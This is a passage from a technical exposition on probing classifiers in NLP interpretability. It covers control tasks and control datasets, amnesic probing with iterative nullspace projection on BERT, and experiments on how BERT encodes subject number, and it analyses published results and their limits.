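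*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) similarly argues that word-type controls don't suit its probe, which counts the letters in words, because a word's identity gives the probe no basis for counting. But the probe could memorise the letter counts of words in its training data, so the argument holds only for words it wasn't trained on.

Another approach, like control functions, compares the activations with something simpler. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one probe on the model's activations and another on counts of short letter sequences in the input text. If the second probe does as well as the first, the model's processing has added nothing that the probe needed. Unlike a test with random labels, this comparison checks whether the real labels follow from surface features of the text. If they do, even a very weak probe will learn them.

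### Why selectivity says nothing about use

Real accuracy and control accuracy both come from probes that read the activations at one layer. Replacing all the layers above it with random weights would change neither accuracy, so selectivity has the same limit as accuracy alone.

High selectivity may make it somewhat more plausible that the model uses the information the probe finds. Pimentel and colleagues mention an argument by Saphra and Lopez that simple probes show whether information is in a form that later computations could easily use. But later layers may still not use it, just as they may use only one of two activations that carry the same information.

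Mehrafarin and Konstas's linear probes are clearly selective and pick out something that the questions in a task have in common. They also averaged their directions over all the questions in a task and turned the model's activation toward the average just before it answered. Accuracy stayed at 46% on Llama and fell from 52% to 50% on Qwen. Directions built separately for each question, using activations already known to give the right answer, raised accuracy to 85% and 86%. The averaged direction isn't the one the probe uses, so this doesn't test the probe's direction. But it does show that a selective probe for a whole task doesn't guarantee a shared direction that changes the model's answers.

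Steering can also work where a probe fails the selectivity check. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, none of the six models passed the check on object colours, but adding a vector that represents the task to the activations still got most of them to perform it, with success rates between 0.48 and 0.90.

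## How control datasets test for a property the model never needed

Selectivity helps to show whether a probe learned its task by itself, but not whether the model needed the property that the probe decodes. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied this by changing the model's training data instead of the probe's labels. They trained models on what they call control datasets, in which a property never varied and so couldn't help with the task, and then checked whether a probe could still decode it. The probe did almost as well as it did on models trained on data in which the property varied.

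### Removing the variation

The models were trained on natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Tense can affect the answer. "The shop was open on Sundays" doesn't entail "The shop is open on Sundays", although only the tense differs. But if a probe can decode tense from a model trained on this task, that doesn't by itself show that the model learned tense because the task required it.

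Ravichander and colleagues started from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. For tense, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which would exclude the pair about the shop. They built two more datasets the same way, one in which the subjects of both main clauses were singular and one in which both direct objects were singular. This left 69,652 pairs for tense, 102,452 for subject number and 43,178 for object number.

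Let $T$ be the correct answer for a pair, $L$ the property and $S$ anything else in the two sentences. If $L$ is constant, it has no uncertainty to share with the answer:

$$I(T; L \mid S) \le H(L \mid S) = 0$$

The property therefore can't help predict the answer, whether alone or in combination with other features.

The experiment then compares a model trained on the control dataset with one trained on a random sample of MultiNLI, in which the property varies. Both training sets have the same number of pairs. Otherwise the second model would have trained on several times more data, which could explain any difference between the models. Ravichander and colleagues froze both models and trained a probe on each one's sentence vectors, using new sentences in which the property varied.

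The models were small even for their time. The simplest, CBOW, adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The other three are BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions and produce a vector for each word. To get one vector for the sentence, one BiLSTM averages these vectors (Avg), another takes the largest value in each dimension (Max), and the third takes the last vector (Last). The probe was an MLP with 200 hidden units.

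The three probing tasks come from *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), which uses different words to carry the property in training and test sentences. If "opened" is the main verb of a training sentence, it is never the main verb of a test sentence, so the probe can't succeed by memorising labels for these words.

### Nearly equal accuracy

The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent. Always guessing the same label would score 50%.

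| Model | Tense, varied | Tense, constant | Subject, varied | Subject, constant | Object, varied | Object, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.36 | 82.20 | 76.55 | 75.69 | 75.49 | 74.38 |
| BiLSTM-Avg | 82.93 | 82.79 | 79.53 | 78.81 | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| BiLSTM-Max | 81.14 | 81.04 | 78.56 | 79.51 | 74.79 | 72.44 |
| BiLSTM-Last | 80.43 | 78.44 | 81.52 | 78.90 | 72.65 | 72.82 |

For BiLSTM-Avg, removing all variation in main-clause tense from the training data lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.14 points. The average gap across the twelve comparisons is 0.8 points and the largest is 2.6. In ten of the twelve, the probe was more accurate on the model trained on data where the property varied, so the variation may raise accuracy slightly. This is uncertain because Ravichander and colleagues give one figure for each model and no spread over repeated runs.

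The control models also did about as well at inference as models trained on the random sample. On past-tense development pairs, BiLSTM-Avg scored 65.08% when trained on the control dataset and 63.53% when trained on the random sample. Ravichander and colleagues take this to confirm that the controlled task doesn't need the property.

Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding: a property is decodable although the training task didn't require it. An accuracy of around 80% on tense is therefore no evidence that a model had to learn tense to do its task. The experiment provides weaker evidence about how much a property's usefulness affects its decodability, because nobody knows how much tense helps on the full MultiNLI. If it helps very little, encoding tense was of little or no use to either model, and we would expect similar accuracies. They acknowledge that it is hard to isolate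 which skills a real dataset requires.

### What the filter leaves in

The filter checks only the main clause. "The guard said that the gate opens at noon" counts as past tense but also contains a present-tense verb, "opens". Likewise, a sentence with a singular subject can contain plural nouns. Training on the filtered pairs may therefore still reward a model for representing the tense or number of these other words.

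These words can also help the probe. Conneau and colleagues found that the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of their test sentences. The subject's number matched the most common number in 75.9% of sentences, and the object's number did in 78.7%. A probe that could read only the majority number in a sentence would therefore get about 76% on subject number, without any information about which noun was the subject. The probes in the table scored between 75.69% and 81.52%. Conneau and colleagues also trained a simple classifier only on the words each sentence contained, and it scored 77.7% on tense, 68.9% on subject number and 64.0% on object number.

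So the property that stayed constant during training was narrower than what the probe could use. This fits Ravichander and colleagues' caution that a probe shows only that some property correlated with the intended one is encoded, not which one. The filter's automatic rules also agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels on only 88 to 89% of sentences, so some pairs in each control dataset probably had the wrong value.

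### Word embeddings bring a second training task

All the models so far started from GloVe, a set of word embeddings pretrained on large amounts of text. GloVe's vectors reflect which words tend to occur near each other. Past-tense verbs occur near words like "yesterday", so their vectors may already encode tense before training on the inference task begins. A probe on the finished model then measures the combined result of GloVe's training and the inference training, but the control dataset only controls for the inference training.

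To estimate the effect, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on the full MultiNLI, starting from either GloVe or random word vectors. In both cases, training could go on to change the vectors. These are the probe accuracies:

| Model | Tense, GloVe | Tense, random | Subject, GloVe | Subject, random | Object, GloVe | Object, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 83.74 | 60.14 | 76.91 | 67.01 | 75.40 | 64.71 |
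| BiLSTM-Avg | 82.48 | 61.40 | 76.53 | 67.68 | 72.29 | 63.87 |
| BiLSTM-Max | 78.34 | 62.89 | 73.96 | 69.51 | 68.53 | 62.84 |
| BiLSTM-Last | 74.61 | 62.96 | 71.82 | 67.45 | 69.27 | 61.32 |

Without GloVe, BiLSTM-Avg loses about two-thirds of its above-chance accuracy on tense. A researcher who probed only the GloVe version might have concluded that the tense information came from inference training, when most of it came from the embeddings.

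Comparing the two tables suggests that inference training even removes some of this information. BiLSTM-Last with GloVe scored 80.43% on tense after training on a random sample of 69,652 pairs, but 74.61% after training on all 392,702. On subject number, the scores were 81.52% and 71.82%, respectively. All nine comparisons for the BiLSTMs go in this direction, though CBOW shows no clear pattern. If these properties were very useful for the task, more training should not make them harder to decode.

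Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the control-dataset experiment with random word vectors, which removes the second training task. Probe accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, and was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied (63.75% and 63.07% for BiLSTM-Avg). Across all three properties, the average gap between the two conditions shrank to 0.3 points.

This version is a cleaner test, but it leaves less accuracy to explain. An accuracy of 61 to 64% on tense is clearly above chance but well below the 77.7% that Conneau and colleagues got from the words alone. The models seem to have lost much of the information about tense in their input. It is a stretch to say that they learned tense, and the remaining accuracy may just come from information that training did not remove.

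### A letter that carries no information

Real sentences make it hard to guarantee that a property is useless, so Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task. The premise and the hypothesis are strings of up to 30 letters, each starting with "a" or "b". The premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter, so "a" entails "ab" but not "ba". The probe has to tell whether a string contains the letter "c", which has no effect on entailment.

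They made four versions of the training data, each with 20,000 pairs, by inserting "c" at a random place after the first letter. The last column gives the probe's accuracy for a BiLSTM with 200 hidden units. Guessing would score 50.2%.

| Version | Which strings get a "c" | What "c" reveals | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | a random half of all strings | nothing | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | premises that start with "a" | the premise's first letter | 93.6 |
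| Partial | all strings that start with "a" | that string's first letter | 91.1 |
| Full | both strings, whenever the answer is "entailed" | the answer | 100.0 |

The model got every development pair right in all four versions. The noise version is the clearest example, because "c" is random and can't help with the answer, yet a probe detects it 90% of the time.

In the "uncorrelated" version, a "c" in the premise could still help a model find the answer. The "c" alone has no correlation with the answer, because the hypothesis is equally likely to start with either letter. But it appears only when the premise starts with "a", so a model could infer the "a" from it instead of reading the premise's first letter, then compare that "a" with the first letter of the hypothesis.

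Ravichander and colleagues also varied the size of the model's vectors from 10 to 600 units. The model's accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the probe was less accurate on the smaller models. They suggest that a model with less capacity is less prone to encoding irrelevant information. Part of the drop may occur simply because a shorter vector gives the probe fewer numbers to use. Making the probe larger did not consistently raise its accuracy, and even the smallest probes were well above chance in the noise version.

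### Why a negative result can be worth more

In an appendix, Ravichander and colleagues tried to train models to do the task without encoding "c". They attached an adversary, a second classifier that learned to detect "c" from the model's vectors while the model learned to make it fail. They then trained a new probe on separate data to see whether it could still decode "c". They repeated this with six levels of adversary influence on the model.

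In the uncorrelated version, the weakest of these settings cut the new probe's accuracy from 93.6% to 62.3%, while the model still got every pair right, so the model can do the task with much less information about "c". In the noise version, no setting lowered the new probe's accuracy. It scored between 94.5% and 100%, higher than without an adversary.

This is why they think a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If a model keeps its accuracy after training has suppressed a property, the task doesn't require that property. A failure to suppress the property doesn't show whether it matters. In the noise version, for example, the one letter that could never help was also the hardest to suppress.

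The same experiment shows the danger of relying on a negative result from a single classifier. In the noise version, the new probe could read "c" almost perfectly from the model, even though the adversary's chance-level accuracy had suggested that "c" was suppressed. A negative result is convincing only if several strong probes, trained from scratch, also fail.

### Whether training put the property there

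Unlike Hewitt and Liang, Ravichander and colleagues didn't compare their trained networks with an untrained one, so we can't tell how much of the 90.3% accuracy in the noise version was due to training.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made this comparison for image models. They generated pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to classify one of the three. Before training, all three features were decodable above chance, and a linear probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image network. Training made the target feature more decodable, unless decoding was already perfect. The other two features became less decodable but stayed above chance.

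These results support incidental encoding, since useless features remained decodable, but they also show that usefulness can affect how decodable a feature is. In MultiNLI that effect may be small because tense and number don't help much with the task, or because holding a property constant also removes any benefit from suppressing it. In Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, colour varies while the network learns shape, so the network may generalise better if it becomes less sensitive to colour. A model trained only on past-tense main clauses gets no comparable signal about main-clause tense. Control datasets could therefore overstate how decodable useless properties remain after training on ordinary data.

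Training doesn't always make useful features more decodable. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour stayed almost perfectly decodable, but shape became less decodable than in the untrained network at two of AlexNet's layers. A feature that becomes less decodable during training may therefore still be useful for the task. The network may just have had an easier alternative, as Hermann and Lampinen suggest when they note that networks favoured the feature that was easier to decode before training.

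Comparisons with untrained networks have since weakened other probing results. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that generates molecules. An untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network's score on every chemical property, and on drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Since the untrained copy scored nearly as well, the trained network's chemical knowledge can't explain its scores.

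The baseline should also match the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looked at whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents where places are in the world. One of its baselines kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything above them. A linear probe on the last layer still explained about 38% of the variation in location. If the baseline had randomised the embeddings too, part of their contribution would have been attributed to the later layers, which is the same confound that GloVe introduced.

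### Not required, but possibly used

Ravichander and colleagues establish that the model didn't need the property to solve the task in its training data. They didn't intervene on the trained model, so whether it uses the property remains open.

A model can even come to use a property that it never needed. Suppose one activation, $a$, is +1 for past tense and −1 for present tense, and the model's score for "entailment" is

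$$\text{score} = s + 2a$$

where $s$ depends on the rest of the sentence. During training on past-tense pairs, $a$ is always +1, so the second term always adds 2. The model can compensate by lowering a constant elsewhere, and nothing in the data pushes the weight on $a$ towards zero. If a researcher then changes $a$ to −1, the score falls by 4 and the answer may change. Tense was useless in training, but changing its encoding affects the output.

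The experiment therefore refutes the argument that if researchers can decode a property from a trained model, the task must have required it. It doesn't show that the models ignore the information the probes found. In his survey, Belinkov similarly concludes only that the result casts doubt on causal claims about a property's effect on the original task.

The claim is also about a dataset, and Ravichander and colleagues point out that a dataset may not require all the skills people associate with its task. For example, people need to understand tense to judge many inferences in English, even if a model can do well on MultiNLI without it.

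### Transformers

Ravichander and colleagues left transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, to future work, and no one appears to have repeated their experiment on one. Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2021) also use the term "control datasets" in *Probing Tasks Under Pressure*, a study of an Italian BERT. But they altered the labels that the probe had to predict, by shuffling them between sentences or drawing them at random, and did not change BERT's training. The probe did far worse on the altered labels, which suggests that it wasn't just learning regularities in the labels. Their method therefore resembles control tasks, and it can't show whether BERT needed any of the probed properties.

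The experiment would be hard to repeat directly on a large language model. Such a model is trained to predict the next word in all kinds of text, and almost any property of language helps with that somewhere. To hold tense constant, researchers would have to filter the entire training corpus and train a new model on what remained.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, study a related question that is easier to test. They ask why transformers encode features at a given position that don't help predict the very next token. They split the training signal for such a feature into three parts:

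- Direct learning comes from predicting the next token at that position.
- Pre-caching comes from predicting later tokens, because later positions can read the feature through attention.
- Circuit sharing comes from using the same weights at every position. If the feature is useful at one position, the weights that compute it there may also compute it where it isn't needed.

Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers to read a series of random tokens and then produce the most frequent one. During the random part, knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help a model predict the next token, since random tokens are unpredictable. Probes could still read that information from normally trained models at those positions. The probes did much worse when the researchers blocked the training signal from later predictions and also gave the two parts of the sequence separate weights.

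They also trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, they found no clear contribution from direct learning (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), but positive contributions from pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91). Linear probes were less accurate on these squares than on those that mattered for the next move.

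So a feature that is useless for the next token may be encoded because it is useful elsewhere in the sequence. In the noise version of the letter task, by contrast, "c" is useless everywhere. But circuit sharing may explain the results on real sentences, because a BiLSTM also applies the same weights to every word. If recognising tense in subordinate clauses helped with inference, the same weights would have processed the main verb too, and the main verb's tense could have become decodable even though it never varied.

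## How amnesic probing removes a property and watches the output

Control tasks and control datasets don't show whether a model uses what a probe finds. To test this, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) erased a property from BERT's activations, ran the rest of the model on the altered activations, and counted how many words BERT still predicted correctly.

Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT's last layer lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. Erasing information about where phrases start didn't lower it at all, although a probe could detect phrase starts with 85% accuracy. So a property can be easy to decode from that layer and still make no difference to the words BERT predicts.

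### Erasing a property

Elazar and colleagues erased properties using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method uses linear probes to find the directions that carry a property, then removes those directions from the activations. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had introduced INLP and tested it mainly on removing gender bias from text representations.

A linear probe with weights $w$ scores an activation $h$ by computing $w^\top h$. The probe's nullspace is the set of all activations for which this score is zero. To move $h$ into the nullspace, INLP subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

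$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Take $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $h = (3, 1)$. The probe's score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times $w$ gives

$$h' = (3 - 1.56,\; 1 - 2.08) = (1.44,\; -1.08)$$

and the new score is 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. Every other activation also ends up with a score of zero, so this probe can no longer tell any two of them apart. The projection does this with the smallest possible change, because (1.44, −1.08) is the point in the nullspace closest to (3, 1).

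One round is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property in another direction. Suppose the activations of singular subjects average (2, 1) and those of plural subjects average (0, 0). The projection moves the singular average to (0.8, −0.6) and leaves the plural average at (0, 0). The two groups still differ, so a second probe can separate them to some extent. INLP trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe scored within one point of the majority rule, which always guesses the most common label.

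Each round also destroys other information. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would turn every activation into (0, 0). BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so they can go through more rounds, but each round removes more dimensions when the property has many labels. A probe for 12 parts of speech has 12 sets of weights, one per label, and each round removes all 12 directions.

INLP also removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

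### From erased activations to a score

In their main experiment, Elazar and colleagues first trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer to confirm that the property was decodable. They then ran INLP and passed the projected vectors to the part of BERT that turns a vector into word probabilities, leaving that part unchanged. BERT's input was the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

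*Amnesic Probing* also reports the KL divergence between BERT's word probabilities before and after the removal. Accuracy changes only when BERT's top choice changes, while the KL divergence also reflects shifts among less likely words.

Almost any damage to the activations could lower BERT's accuracy, so a drop alone isn't enough to show that BERT used the property. For each removal, Elazar and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. If random removal does at least as much harm as amnesic removal, they conclude that there is no evidence that BERT used the property.

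Another control checks whether INLP removed more than the property. They gave the correct label back to BERT as 32 extra numbers attached to each projected vector, and retrained the word-prediction layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the damage. If it doesn't, INLP must have removed something else that mattered. (Elazar and colleagues call this the selectivity control, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

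Elazar and colleagues also considered using Hewitt and Liang's control task, but argued that it doesn't suit this purpose. A probe solves a control task by recognising words, so running INLP on such a probe erases word identity, which BERT needs to predict a word. They tried it anyway, and the removal did more harm than removing random directions but less than removing the linguistic properties.

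### What BERT lost

"Amnesic Probing" tests six properties. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation to its parent, such as subject or object. Part-of-speech tags count as two properties, a fine set of 45 labels and a coarse set of 12. Entity labels mark names, such as those of people and places. The last two properties are whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

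| Property | Majority rule | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After amnesic removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Entity label | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
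| Phrase start | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Phrase end | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Removing the 264 directions that INLP found lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by less than five. The KL divergence was 3.21 after amnesic removal and 0.36 after random removal.

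When INLP removed phrase-start information, BERT's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%. The KL divergence was 0.01 for both the amnesic and the random removal, so BERT's less likely choices hardly changed either. The probe had identified phrase starts with 85.12% accuracy, well above the majority rule's 59.25%, so there was information for INLP to remove.

Restoring the coarse part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 97.26%, and restoring entity labels or phrase boundaries raised it to between 96% and 97%. These scores are above the original 94% because retraining helps on its own. When Elazar and colleagues gave intact vectors the same labels and retraining, accuracy rose by three to four points, so full recovery means about 97% or 98%. Fine part-of-speech labels brought accuracy to 92.68%, a few points short of full recovery. Dependency labels brought it to only 73.78%, so INLP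 had clearly removed much more than those labels.

The part-of-speech result also holds for autoregressive models, which predict each word from the words before it. *LEACE* (2023) reports that erasing part of speech with a different removal method made several such models much worse at predicting text, while erasing a random subspace had little or no effect.

### When BERT can't see the word

Reproducing a visible word is an odd test of a language model, since BERT learned by filling in hidden ones. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word masked:

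| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After amnesic removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.19 | 820 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Fine part of speech | 78.32 | 675 | 56.98 | 24.69 | 6.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.40 | 240 | 56.98 | 54.55 | 33.28 |
| Entity label | 90.68 | 95 | 57.71 | 56.88 | 48.39 |
| Phrase start | 85.53 | 35 | 57.71 | 57.46 | 56.89 |
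| Phrase end | 83.21 | 52 | 57.71 | 57.27 | 56.19 |

The pattern is similar, but removing phrase boundaries now does slightly more harm than removing random directions, by 0.6 points for starts and 1.1 for ends. This makes sense, since grammatical structure should matter more when BERT has to work out a word from its context. The effect is still tiny, even though a probe decodes these properties with about 85% accuracy.

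The pattern of BERT's errors suggests that INLP did target parts of speech. Removing the coarse tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28% and on determiners from 82.29% to 16.64%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. BERT began to put content words where grammatical ones belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and". Across 12,700 positions for determiners, conjunctions and punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. General damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce this specific confusion, and random removal slightly raised accuracy on determiners.

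Elazar and colleagues also erased single part-of-speech distinctions. Erasing the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered overall accuracy from 56.98% to 51.04%. Erasing the one between nouns and all other words lowered it only to 55.79%, slightly below the 56.05 to 56.49% left after random removal. A result for part of speech as a whole therefore averages over distinctions that matter a lot and others that hardly matter.

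The dependency result in the masked table is uninformative because INLP and the random control each removed 820 directions from a space with 768 dimensions. Both left an accuracy of 4.67%, which is what BERT scores when the vector contains nothing. BERT scored 20.46% with the dependency labels restored, so that is roughly the accuracy possible from the labels alone.

In the experiment with visible words, restoring the dependency labels and retraining the word-prediction layer raised accuracy from 7.05% to 73.78%. If the labels alone give about 20% accuracy, most of the recovery must have come from information still in the projected vectors, which the retrained layer could use but the original layer couldn't. Part of the original drop therefore came from giving the layer vectors unlike those it was trained on, rather than from losing the information. Retraining the layer on the projected vectors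 without the labels would show how much the labels add, but Elazar and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Does probe accuracy track importance?

Elazar and colleagues conclude more broadly from the table for visible words that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with how important the property is to BERT. They report a Spearman correlation of "8.5" with a p-value of 0.871. They evidently mean 0.085, since Spearman correlation compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1.

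This claim is much weaker than the result for phrase boundaries. With six properties, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment could have missed even a strong relationship, so a high p-value is little evidence that there is none.

The correlation also depends heavily on how one measures importance. Recomputed from the table, the correlation between probe accuracy and the word accuracy left after removal is 0.086. Removing a more important property leaves less accuracy, so the correlation with the size of the drop is −0.086. The drop does not account for the random control, so one could instead measure importance as the accuracy after random removal minus the accuracy after amnesic removal. This difference is 27.73 points for coarse part of speech and −0.46 for phrase starts.

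Probe accuracy has a similar problem. The probe for entity labels has the highest accuracy, 93.53%, but always guessing the most common label already scores 86.09%. The probe for dependency labels has the lowest accuracy but beats the majority rule by 65 points. These are the correlations for each choice, calculated from the two tables (the majority rule is the same in both settings):

| Measure of decodability | Measure of importance | Word visible | Word masked |
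|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Drop in word accuracy | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| Probe accuracy | Random minus amnesic | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Gain over majority rule | Drop in word accuracy | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Gain over majority rule | Random minus amnesic | 0.52 | 0.09 |

None of these is significant, and they range from strongly negative to strongly positive. Someone could use this table to argue either that decodable properties are usually important or that they are usually unimportant.

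Removing dependency labels caused the largest drop in accuracy, but that drop probably overstates their importance. Removing 738 random directions was enough to cut accuracy to 12.31%, and the floor is about 4.67%. Amnesic removal could therefore lower accuracy by only about eight points more than random removal did, and it lowered it by five. With so little room left, the comparison with random removal can't show how important the labels are either. Excluding dependency labels from the analysis raises the correlation between probe accuracy and the drop from −0.09 to 0.60 for visible words.

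The random control may also be too harsh when INLP removes this many directions, because removing the same number of random directions can change the vectors more. INLP counts one direction per label per round, and the directions for different labels can overlap, so the vectors may lose fewer dimensions than the number of directions removed. Random directions almost never overlap. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the masked experiment and found that removing 738 dependency directions with INLP reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. The vectors also stayed more similar to the originals than after random removal (average cosine similarity 0.50, compared with 0.19).

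Elazar and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that removing more for some properties than for others makes it hard to compare the properties' importance, and they decline to claim that dependency information is more important than part of speech. But a correlation with importance requires ranking the properties this way.

The finding on phrase boundaries doesn't depend on a ranking. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that whatever a probe decodes must affect the output, and INLP produced this one by removing only 36 directions. Millière cites the paper for the more modest conclusion that high decoding accuracy doesn't always indicate a major causal effect.

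*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives similar counterexamples from networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes could decode many puzzle features from the networks' activations, but removing the corresponding directions had either a weak effect or about the same effect as random controls.

### Removing a property from earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues first changed only the last layer. They then removed properties from each earlier layer in turn and let the layers above process the result. They scored each layer by the difference in final word-prediction accuracy between random and amnesic removal.

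With the target word visible, a probe could read coarse part of speech at every layer with more than 80% accuracy. Removing part of speech hurt word prediction most at layer 11, by 40.99 points, though probe accuracy gave little sign that this layer would stand out. Removing entity labels also did the most damage at layer 11, by 31.09 points. At some layers, removing a property improved word prediction.

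When the word was masked, removing coarse part of speech affected the output most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. Probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, so the information that mattered around layer 3 was hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in image models that count objects. When researchers replaced the middle-layer activations at the objects' positions with activations from another image, the model's answer flipped, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count at those positions, but replacing the activations no longer affected the answer.

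These results partly conflict with a 2019 proposal by Tenney and colleagues that BERT handles language in stages, with parts of speech in early layers and entities in later ones. They based the proposal on where probes could most easily extract each property, and they studied a larger version of BERT.

But the damage from erasing a property at one layer doesn't reliably measure that layer's importance, because later layers can rebuild what INLP removed. Elazar and colleagues checked this by erasing coarse part of speech from one layer and training new probes on the layers above. When the word was visible, erasing it from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for higher layers. BERT could still identify the word after an early removal, and a word usually reveals its part of speech. Early removals may therefore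 have done little damage because later layers restored the information, even if BERT normally uses it in the early layers.

### Testing a behaviour that needs the property

Word prediction depends on so many properties that a drop in accuracy doesn't show what the model used the removed property for. Average accuracy over all words can also hide a serious failure. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, deleting one of the network's two internal states barely changed the accuracy of individual output tokens, but the rate of valid paths fell by 32.5%.

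Lasri and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a behaviour that requires the property. To choose between "goes" and "go" in the sentence about the boy and the keys, BERT needs the subject's number. BERT was known to do well on such sentences, so it must get this information somehow. They tested whether it uses the encoding that linear probes find.

They ran INLP on grammatical number at each layer, at the position of either the subject or the masked verb. The table shows the drop in BERT's accuracy at choosing the right verb form, in percentage points. Layer 0 is the word embeddings.

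| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed at the subject | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at the verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point in higher layers. INLP removed no more than 70 directions here, so this comparison is much fairer than the one for dependency labels.

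At layer 10, a probe can still read the subject's number almost perfectly from the subject's own position, but removing it there makes no difference to the verb. When it is removed from the same position at layer 4, performance on the verb drops by 28 points. BERT uses the encoding early on, but once the information has reached other words, the encoding at that position is no longer used. A claim that a model uses a property therefore has to specify the layer, the position and the behaviour.

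Lasri and colleagues also swapped the directions. Removing the verb's number directions from the subject did not harm BERT's performance, and removing the subject's number directions from the masked verb had little effect. This is a more demanding control than removing random directions, because the swapped directions do carry number, but for other words. The results make general damage an unlikely cause of the losses in the table.

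Layer 8 shows how misleading a small effect can be. Removing number from the subject costs 4 points and removing it from the verb costs nothing, although BERT must still have the information somewhere, because it goes on to choose the right verb. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found it by changing all positions in the sentence at once. They also reversed the encoding instead of just removing it:

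$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$$

Here $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ are the directions that INLP finds, each scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_j$ is how far the activation lies along $b_j$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary removal, while $\alpha = 2$ moves the activation to the opposite side of the nullspace. In the earlier example, $\alpha = 2$ changes (3, 1) to (−0.12, −3.16) and the probe's score from 2.6 to −2.6. If the model uses this direction to determine grammatical number, it should now treat a singular subject as plural.

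At layer 8, with eight directions and $\alpha = 5$, BERT went from choosing the right verb form 91.7% of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6% of the time. When only the subject's position was changed, it still chose correctly 57.5% of the time. The reversal is stronger evidence that BERT uses the property than a removal can provide. General damage might reduce BERT to guessing between "is" and "are", but it would be unlikely to make BERT choose the wrong form so consistently.

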